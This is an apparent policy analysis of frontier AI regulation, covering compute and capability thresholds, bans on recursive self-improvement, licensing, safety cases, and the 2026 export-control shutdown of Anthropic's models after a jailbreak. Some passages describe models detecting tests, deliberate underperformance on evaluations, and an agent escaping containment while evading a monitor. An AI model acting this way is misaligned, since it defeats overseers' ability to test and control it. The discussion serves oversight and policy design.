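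Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in that second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 had 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit between those losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers don't pay for low loss.

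Kaplan's third objection is that companies would turn to heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could magnify any flaw in the training rewards. In Anthropic's automated audits of four related models, the smallest scored worst for misaligned behaviour (3.19) and the largest scored best (2.67). Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is much stronger evidence and is enough to rule out loss as the only limit.

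Loss could still serve as an early warning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. According to 机器之心, they saw no matching acceleration in the capability index. A regulator who used older data to convert between loss and the index would set the limit in the wrong place.

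### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold is the type most closely tied to the actual danger. The developer or regulator names an ability, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, and testers then check whether the model has it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test much like the 2025 biology trial, in which novices attempt the main steps of a simulated attack with or without the model. The law would have to state how much the model is allowed to raise their success rate.

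Such trials are slow, and even a large one may give no clear answer. Benchmarks are quicker, but they stop separating the best models once those models score near the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. A model can't legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A legal threshold of 85% would have covered every leading model since 2023 without distinguishing among them.

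The problem now affects tests of whether models can do AI research, which matter most for a rule about self-improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The funder Open Philanthropy had already warned, in a 2025 call for research proposals, that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected of them.

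A model that detects when it is being tested is a worse problem than a saturated benchmark, because the test can then make a dangerous system look safe. If a high score means a ban, developers could cause the same error by trying less hard to bring out the model's best performance. Evaluators therefore need access to the model without its filters, enough time to prepare it for the task, and records of its reasoning, which might show that it detected the test.

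Secret criteria, like the classified benchmark in the June executive order, make cheating harder. But they prevent developers from planning around the threshold and outsiders from checking whether officials apply it evenly. A better compromise would be to publish the ability being tested and the score that triggers the rule, and keep only the test questions secret.

Loose wording can also undermine a capability threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill from Sanders' office, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current frontier models arguably meet that definition already. The Future of Life Institute's wording, "essentially all"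 cognitive tasks, sets a far higher bar. The difference matters because a federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system under the bill, and offenders could face 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development", which the summary does not define.

### Defining recursive self-improvement

According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), a package introduced on 7 December includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that anyone knows what such a ban would prohibit, and asks whether it would cover an engineer who has a coding agent improve the training software, or an agent that runs experiments itself and keeps whatever works best.

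Lorica distinguishes a bounded improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements, but one change can be both. Suppose an agent rewrites the software that feeds data to a model, making training 5% faster, and an engineer checks the code. The change is limited, yet every later model will train faster, including the one behind the next coding agent. Read literally, a ban on AI that improves the process of building its successors would cover this change and stop work that AI companies do every day.

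Most supporters of a ban fear a narrower process, a loop in which AI systems choose the changes, test them and use the improved model in the next round, with nobody able to intervene. The coding agent doesn't fit that description. The agent that runs experiments is a borderline case, depending on who decides what to do with the results.

Three American bills deal with the problem in different ways. Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban recursive self-improvement until an agency approves it, and would apply the same ban to a model that alters its own main goals or the controls used to contain it or shut it down. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) bases its description of the bill on a summary that Khanna released in September. California's SB 27 would limit how much computing power a company can use for the work and delay the use of each new model for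 AI research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would impose no ban, but would let federal evaluators request companies' figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of work done without human review (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*).

| Case | Khanna's bill | SB 27 | Monitoring Act |
|---|---|---|---|
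| An engineer uses a coding agent to speed up training | Unclear, probably allowed | Allowed, but uses up some of the limit | Allowed, may appear in the figures |
| An agent runs experiments and picks the best | Unclear | Allowed within the limit | Allowed, and measured |
| A model trains its successor with nobody's approval | Banned, unless "self" means only the same model | Allowed within the limit, after the delay | Allowed, and measured |
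| People design a better model without AI | Outside the ban | Uses up some of the limit | Not measured |

The entries for SB 27 assume that the limit covers all AI research and development, as *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) instead describes a limit on recursive self-improvement itself, which would bring back the problem of defining it. The limit would apply to the five fastest-moving developers, and a state office would adjust it every quarter.

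Khanna's approach most directly targets the feared loop of AI improving AI, but a developer could argue that the ban doesn't cover a model that trains a different, stronger model, because the first model has not literally improved itself. Vagueness matters most when the penalties are severe, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't make clear what they forbid. A looser definition is workable in AB 1 because the bill would add recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks that developers must manage, without banning it.

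SB 27's approach is easier to apply but covers much more work that is harmless. Because its limit is a percentage, its effect also depends on the total it applies to. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing power to 20%. If its total computing power then grows 3.3 times, it is using as much for this research as before the cut. To prevent this, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute limit.

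Other proposals regulate when a company can start using a new model for AI research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested waiting some days so that evaluators can test the model first. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would require a model to be public before its developer could use it this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears this would create perverse incentives. For example, a company in a hurry would release a model too early. Lorica adds that public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools. Amodei's shorter delay seems better, provided someone other than the developer decides whether the model has passed.

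A ban could instead require human approval before an AI-designed change goes into the training of a more capable model. That would allow the coding agent in Lorica's question, as long as an engineer reviewed its work. But an engineer who had to approve 400 changes in an eight-hour day would have only 72 seconds for each. The law would also have to specify which changes need a full review and how many one person may approve in a day.

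## Reporting duties, pre-release review and licensing

A threshold determines which developers a rule covers. The rule must also state what those developers have to do, which could range from filing a report to stopping work completely. The table lists the tools from mildest to strictest.

| Tool | What the developer must do | What the state learns | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Publish a safety plan and report serious failures | What the developer has noticed and admits | Usually a fine, but the model stays available |
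| Outside audits | Open its records and systems to an independent examiner | Whether the developer did what it promised | A fine, or a missing audit that customers can see |
| Pre-release review | Let officials test the model first | What the model does in the government's own tests | Nothing formal if the review is voluntary, an illegal release if it is compulsory |
| Licensing | Meet a standard and wait for approval | The test results and the developer's argument for safety | Any release is illegal |
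| Withdrawal | Take the model offline or stop distributing it | Little that is new | Fines, court orders, perhaps prosecution |

The stricter tools depend on the milder ones, since a regulator that receives no incident reports will not know which model to withdraw. If officials object to a model or haven't finished testing it, the developer may still release it under pre-release review, but has to wait under a licensing system.

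The value of an audit depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause went further, asking the Senate for compulsory, independent audits against standards written by the government, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). An auditor hired by a company to check only the company's own promises will not discover that those promises were too weak.

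### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing frontier models.

They first had to develop a classified benchmark that tests what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting other officials, how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model whose only dangerous abilities were in biology would not qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the public cannot comment on the secret criteria, although it can usually comment on federal standards. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building would qualify.

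The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer. If the government had access for the full 30 days and the partners then had exclusive access for 45, the public would get the model 75 days after the review began.

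The order does not penalize developers that decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

Finally, a clause states that nothing "in this section" authorizes a compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a statute, and the order does not invoke one. The clause also protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials may do under Section 3, while Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, such as export controls. Section 5 also states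 that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that felt coerced would need some other legal ground to sue.

### A framework nobody has published

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete but declined to describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Almost everything known about its contents comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

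*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing sources, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies would carry out the 30-day review, during which the model would be kept in a high-security environment. Few of the company's employees could use it, and logs would record who did. Open-weight models are exempt, though Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials were considering including them.

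Companies had commented on a draft of the Trump administration's AI framework, but officials let nobody photograph the final version at the meeting where they presented it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that even the companies involved were working from memory. One source, describing how the framework defines a frontier model, said the government expects companies to know when they are making one. The framework also has no process for reporting incidents to the public, although OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack about two weeks before the meeting.

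This secrecy helps large companies, because a start-up cannot prepare for a review whose terms only its larger rivals have seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups on the left and right want the document published.

### Voluntary in name

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement *de facto* licensing, meaning licensing in practice without a law behind it. The center published this argument in August as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October, Conner (2026) discussed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

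Conner argues that the administration now does what a licensing authority does. It sets the standard, has a say in who gets a model early, and decides when the public can have it. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had requested this. Sam Altman called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release. Conner concludes that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

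That last step is a plausible inference about motive. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said at the time that such a process should not become "the long-term default", so it was not an eager participant. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), an anonymous source says companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, so the complaint does not come only from Trump's opponents. A CNBC report reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two anonymous sources for its headline claim, but also cites a White House official who denied that the government approves releases.

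No law makes it illegal to release a model without permission, so strictly speaking there is no licence. OpenAI could have released its model anyway and challenged any retaliation in court. But a company with that much revenue at stake is unlikely to take the risk, so Conner's term is fair for closed models from large American developers. It does not fit open-weight or Chinese models, which the framework does not cover.

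The arrangement is in one way worse for developers than a real licence, because a licensing law would normally give an applicant published criteria, a deadline and a written refusal to appeal against. Without these protections, Conner notes, an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. Conner does not oppose the power itself, and accepts that the June order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Conner proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to compulsory disclosure and review by the courts.

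### What the NSA does with unreleased models

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". The article compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

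VandeHei's claim is hard to check because he names no source, model or date and gives no reason for any rejection. He attributes the rejections to the administration, not to the NSA itself. "Several" may include the Anthropic and OpenAI models whose restrictions were already public. If it doesn't, the government has blocked models that most people have never heard of.

Officials have said much less on the record. In August the NSA's deputy director, Kosiba, confirmed conversations with frontier companies but did not disclose whether any of them had given the agency an unreleased system (Defense One, 2026). On 8 December the NSA said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026). It was responding to reports about encryption research, so its statement is not clearly a denial that anyone had rejected models.

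VandeHei approves of the NSA's role and argues that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the best models. Representative Lori Trahan replies that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Both could be right, since the NSA could run the cyber tests while a civilian agency made the decision, published its reasons and answered for it in court.

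### Public duties in Europe and the states

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold. Developers do not need permission to release these models, but they must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

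A code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed and Meta has not, fills in the details. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days after noticing it, which would have met the five-day deadline. However, deadlines only work if companies recognize incidents when they happen, and a regulator might have counted from the alert of 27 June, which staff looked into and dismissed.

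The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so there are not yet enough decisions to show how readily it would order a recall. A recall could not reach open weights that people had already downloaded.

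American states require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, which helps explain why the law did not cover the July attack. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours. Neither law lets the state block a release.

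### China's filing system

China's main procedure, called a filing, works much like a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the results with the internet regulator. Officials also test the service, and the company normally launches only after they accept the filing. Under guidance from 2024, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and reach a 90% pass rate on samples of the model's answers. A company that launches without filing risks having the service suspended.

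Because the rules mostly cover content, the state learns little about whether a model could run a cyberattack. The rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public, so they would not reveal dangerous internal use.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cites China as a warning that registration can turn into a government veto over products and speech. The institute argues that if officials can block a company's revenue, they can extract concessions unrelated to safety. This could happen under any approval system, even a well-intentioned one. This risk is a good reason to list the permitted grounds for refusal in the law and let courts enforce the list, but not to give up testing.

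### Four bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of the largest models take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. They would have to hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Developers that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would not create a licensing system, because it sets no score that a model must reach. A developer that cooperated could release a model that had done badly in the tests.

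Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three newer bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| Bill | Who tests | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Release by a developer that has not taken part |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organizations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
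| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organizations | Any release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy; draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Release of an unacceptably dangerous model, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing law. As Hashim and colleagues observe, it would in effect formalize what the administration already does, which would at least give developers a legal process. The SAFE AI Act goes further in another respect, by having evaluators test models before companies use them internally. It would also let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which could rule out fully automated research. Its weakness is that, although the power to issue emergency halts would start almost at once, most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

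Any of these bills that has not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### What the companies asked for

On 30 November, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits within hours of each other. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarizes their requests, which differ greatly.

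Anthropic asked for the most extensive regulation. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators based inside companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new model to build the next one. Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training runs and releases. Of the bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act is closest to these proposals.

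OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. In a commentary, Downes (2026) dismisses this proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a threshold with a real examiner would be a limit, but the proposal depends on who the examiner is. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis asked for the least, endorsing Prime Minister Burnham's call for a global agreement on human control.

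David Sacks replied that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and the makers of small custom models cannot. This is a sound objection to any law that covers small models, but thresholds for compute or revenue would exempt most of them. The objection is weaker against a power to block training runs, which would mostly affect Anthropic and its closest rivals. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

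### Safety cases

A developer asked to prove that its safeguards are sufficient can set out the proof in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988 killed 167 people. The operator, who knows the platform best, writes the case, and a regulator must accept it before the platform may operate.

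The writer starts with a main claim, such as "using this model inside the company will not cause a serious cyberattack", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several kinds of argument that an AI model is safe. A developer can argue that the model is unable to do the harm, that controls would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. Inability becomes harder to argue as models improve, and trustworthiness is hard to support while models can detect tests. Safety cases for the strongest models therefore depend heavily on controls.

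Suppose an agent tries to break out of its test environment once a year. The environment fails to contain it 1% of the time, and a separate monitor misses 1% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, an undetected escape should happen about once in 10,000 years. But an agent capable of escaping may also be able to avoid the monitor. If the monitor misses half of escapes, an undetected one should happen about once in 200 years. These numbers are invented, but a reviewer should check whether a safety estimate relies on an unstated assumption that safeguards fail independently.

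The value of a safety case depends on who judges it. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. AI developers have an even stronger reason to look for evidence of safety, because they want to release the product. The judge should therefore be someone the developer doesn't choose or pay, who has access to the model and the raw test results, and who has time to look for evidence that the model is unsafe. An NSA team could judge the cyber evidence. CAISI is the natural choice for the rest, but it would first need a permanent leader and many more staff.

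### Lessons from drugs and reactors

People who want AI to be licensed often cite drug licensing. Some of its features carry over well, such as testing in stages, putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer, and monitoring after approval. The history also shows how much the default matters. Before 1962, an American drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Executive Order 14409 similarly lets the developer proceed after 30 days, but it gives the reviewer no formal way to restart the clock.

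The kind of evidence the FDA relies on works less well for AI models. The FDA approves a fixed substance for stated uses, and a trial on several thousand patients can show how often it causes a given side effect. An AI model has too many uses to list, and its developer may update it every few weeks. The worst harms may be rare, or may come from people deliberately looking for a weakness, so a trial with ordinary users would miss them.

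Nuclear power is a closer match in one respect, because an accident harms people who never chose to use the product. American regulators have traditionally required one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. AI regulators could similarly make separate decisions on training a model and using it. Nuclear regulators also station inspectors at every plant, much as the SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The three newest AI bills would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business.

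The numerical safety limits that nuclear regulators use are harder to apply to AI. Engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from known physics and records of how often pumps and valves fail. No comparable records exist for AI agents, and an agent, unlike a valve, may look for a way around the safeguard. Review could also be too slow. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug about ten months after accepting it for review, and an AI developer may have replaced its model by then. A licensing body for AI could keep up better by approving a developer's containment and testing methods in advance, then checking each new model against them in a few weeks.

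## Export controls and emergency orders

No American statute gives officials a general power to take a dangerous AI model off the market. When a jailbreak alarmed officials in June 2026, they used export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries. This worked within hours, but nobody has established that the law covers a model that stays on American servers.

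### Licences, lists and letters

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which commercial goods, software and technology need an export licence. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations and maintains a list that gives sensitive items a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. For example, a company can ship an advanced AI chip to Britain without a licence but needs one to ship the same chip to China.

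"Technology" in these rules means information needed to develop, produce or use something. People can carry information abroad in their heads, so the rules also cover "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled designs to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to China. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals", a group that includes refugees. It also exempts fundamental research that scientists would ordinarily publish. This exemption covers most university work on AI but not a company's secrets.

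BIS usually changes its rules by publishing new ones. An "is informed" letter is quicker, because it binds one company as soon as it arrives. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

Until 2025 export controls affected AI mainly through chips. In August 2022 BIS sent letters telling Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to export their best AI chips to China, and in October it published general rules on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes this as a common sequence, with private letters about particular customers followed by public rules.

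In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the export control list for the first time. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Customers would not have needed a licence to use such a model over the internet. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said stifled innovation, and would not enforce it in the meantime. Chris McGuire, an export control specialist, noted in an interview with ChinaTalk that the same administration then imposed its own, much broader controls by letter.

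### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters against dangerous cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5 has fewer filters and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending software. Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

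The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and used export controls only when that failed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention such a request. Anthropic says a letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June without details of the security concern, and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

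Bloomberg later obtained the letter, and News Times carried its story as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, could access either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. He cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence services might use, but did not explain why these two models needed controls.

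Anthropic cut off Americans, which the letter did not require, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Knowing where users were would not have been enough, since the order covered a French student in Boston but not a permanent resident from France. Many requests also came from other companies' software, with no person logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists internal tools, autonomous agents and sales platforms among the places where a model may be embedded. Even a very accurate check would miss many people. If a service had 100 million users, half of them foreign, a check that detected 99% of the foreign users would still admit 500,000 of them. Each admission could violate a law that carries up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

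Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the model with more filters, stayed offline for everyone. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)).

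### Was the danger real?

The best argument for the order rests on what officials knew on 12 June. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and so with a strong interest in protecting it, had bypassed Fable 5's filters within days of the launch. Anthropic itself had considered the model behind those filters too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, cites David Sacks, who said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

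If that was right, officials could not wait months for a new rule, and the review system that Trump had set up ten days earlier was voluntary, so they could not force anyone to comply. A hosted model is also easy to restore after a mistaken shutdown, while the damage from a successful attack on a power grid may be irreversible. The official who spoke to Axios said the government needed time, perhaps a few weeks, to harden its own systems. A Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman gives another reason, the fear that military intelligence services in China or Russia would misuse the most advanced models.

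Anthropic responds that the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested on this task could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's original statement mentioned the discovery of minor, already known flaws but not the exploit code, and this omission is a reason not to rely on the company's account alone.

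An outside security researcher who reviewed the findings, quoted by the R Street Institute, said that Amazon's team had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and called the government's response an "own goal". Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. But when asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he replied that assessing models was CAISI's job. If CAISI did think highly of the old safeguards, it is unclear which evaluation supported the order.

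On the public evidence, the jailbreak was probably minor, though a secret assessment could change that conclusion. The order was poorly targeted even if Sacks was right. It restricted only foreigners, although an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy. It also covered Mythos 5, so the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing lost their best tool for two weeks. And because it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, it risked excluding some of the people who could repair the filters.

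The government won some concessions through the shutdown. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and promised officials earlier access to future models and quicker warning of jailbreaks. But *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. The filter deals with only one technique, and others will follow. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that technology companies always believe they can fix such problems and that no fix is ever permanent. If he is right, a government that withdraws a model after every jailbreak will have to keep withdrawing models.

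### Is a reply an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. The first, Section 744.22 of the regulations, restricts exports for military intelligence use in named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Paragraph (b) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of the risk that they will reach military intelligence users in those countries. The second, Section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code, covers emerging technologies essential to national security. Government agencies identify these technologies together, with a chance for the public to comment, and the Commerce Department controls their export. The section expressly allows interim controls by letter.

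Each provision has a gap as a legal basis for the letter. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. The government's best reply is that only a worldwide rule prevents diversion, because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account in Canada. That would justify a wide control, though Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that it knew of no precedent for one covering all countries and uses. Section 4817 allows a quick letter, but arguably only for a technology that has already been through the identification process. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this and what evidence he had of a military intelligence use.

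Both provisions also apply only if there is an export, re-export or transfer. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes sending an item out of the United States or "releasing" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Section 734.15 defines a release as an inspection that reveals the technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but does not see the weights or the code.

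Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, controlling its dangerous outputs and controlling any access to it. The table applies this distinction to some typical cases.

| Transaction | What the foreign person receives | Do the export rules fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A British engineer at Anthropic works on the weights in California | The weights | Yes, if the weights are controlled technology |
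| A customer in Toronto has Fable 5 edit a contract | Ordinary text | Hardly |
| A customer abroad obtains working attack code | Perhaps information needed to use a controlled cyber tool | Arguably, for that reply |
| A rival abroad distils the model from millions of replies | Part of the model's ability | Only with a broad reading of "release" |

The government's best theory concerns attack code, because some replies containing it might themselves count as "technology". But the letter named the models, not any category of reply. Attack code is also a tiny share of what a model produces, so the theory justifies a ban on all foreign use only if the filters fail badly, which is disputed.

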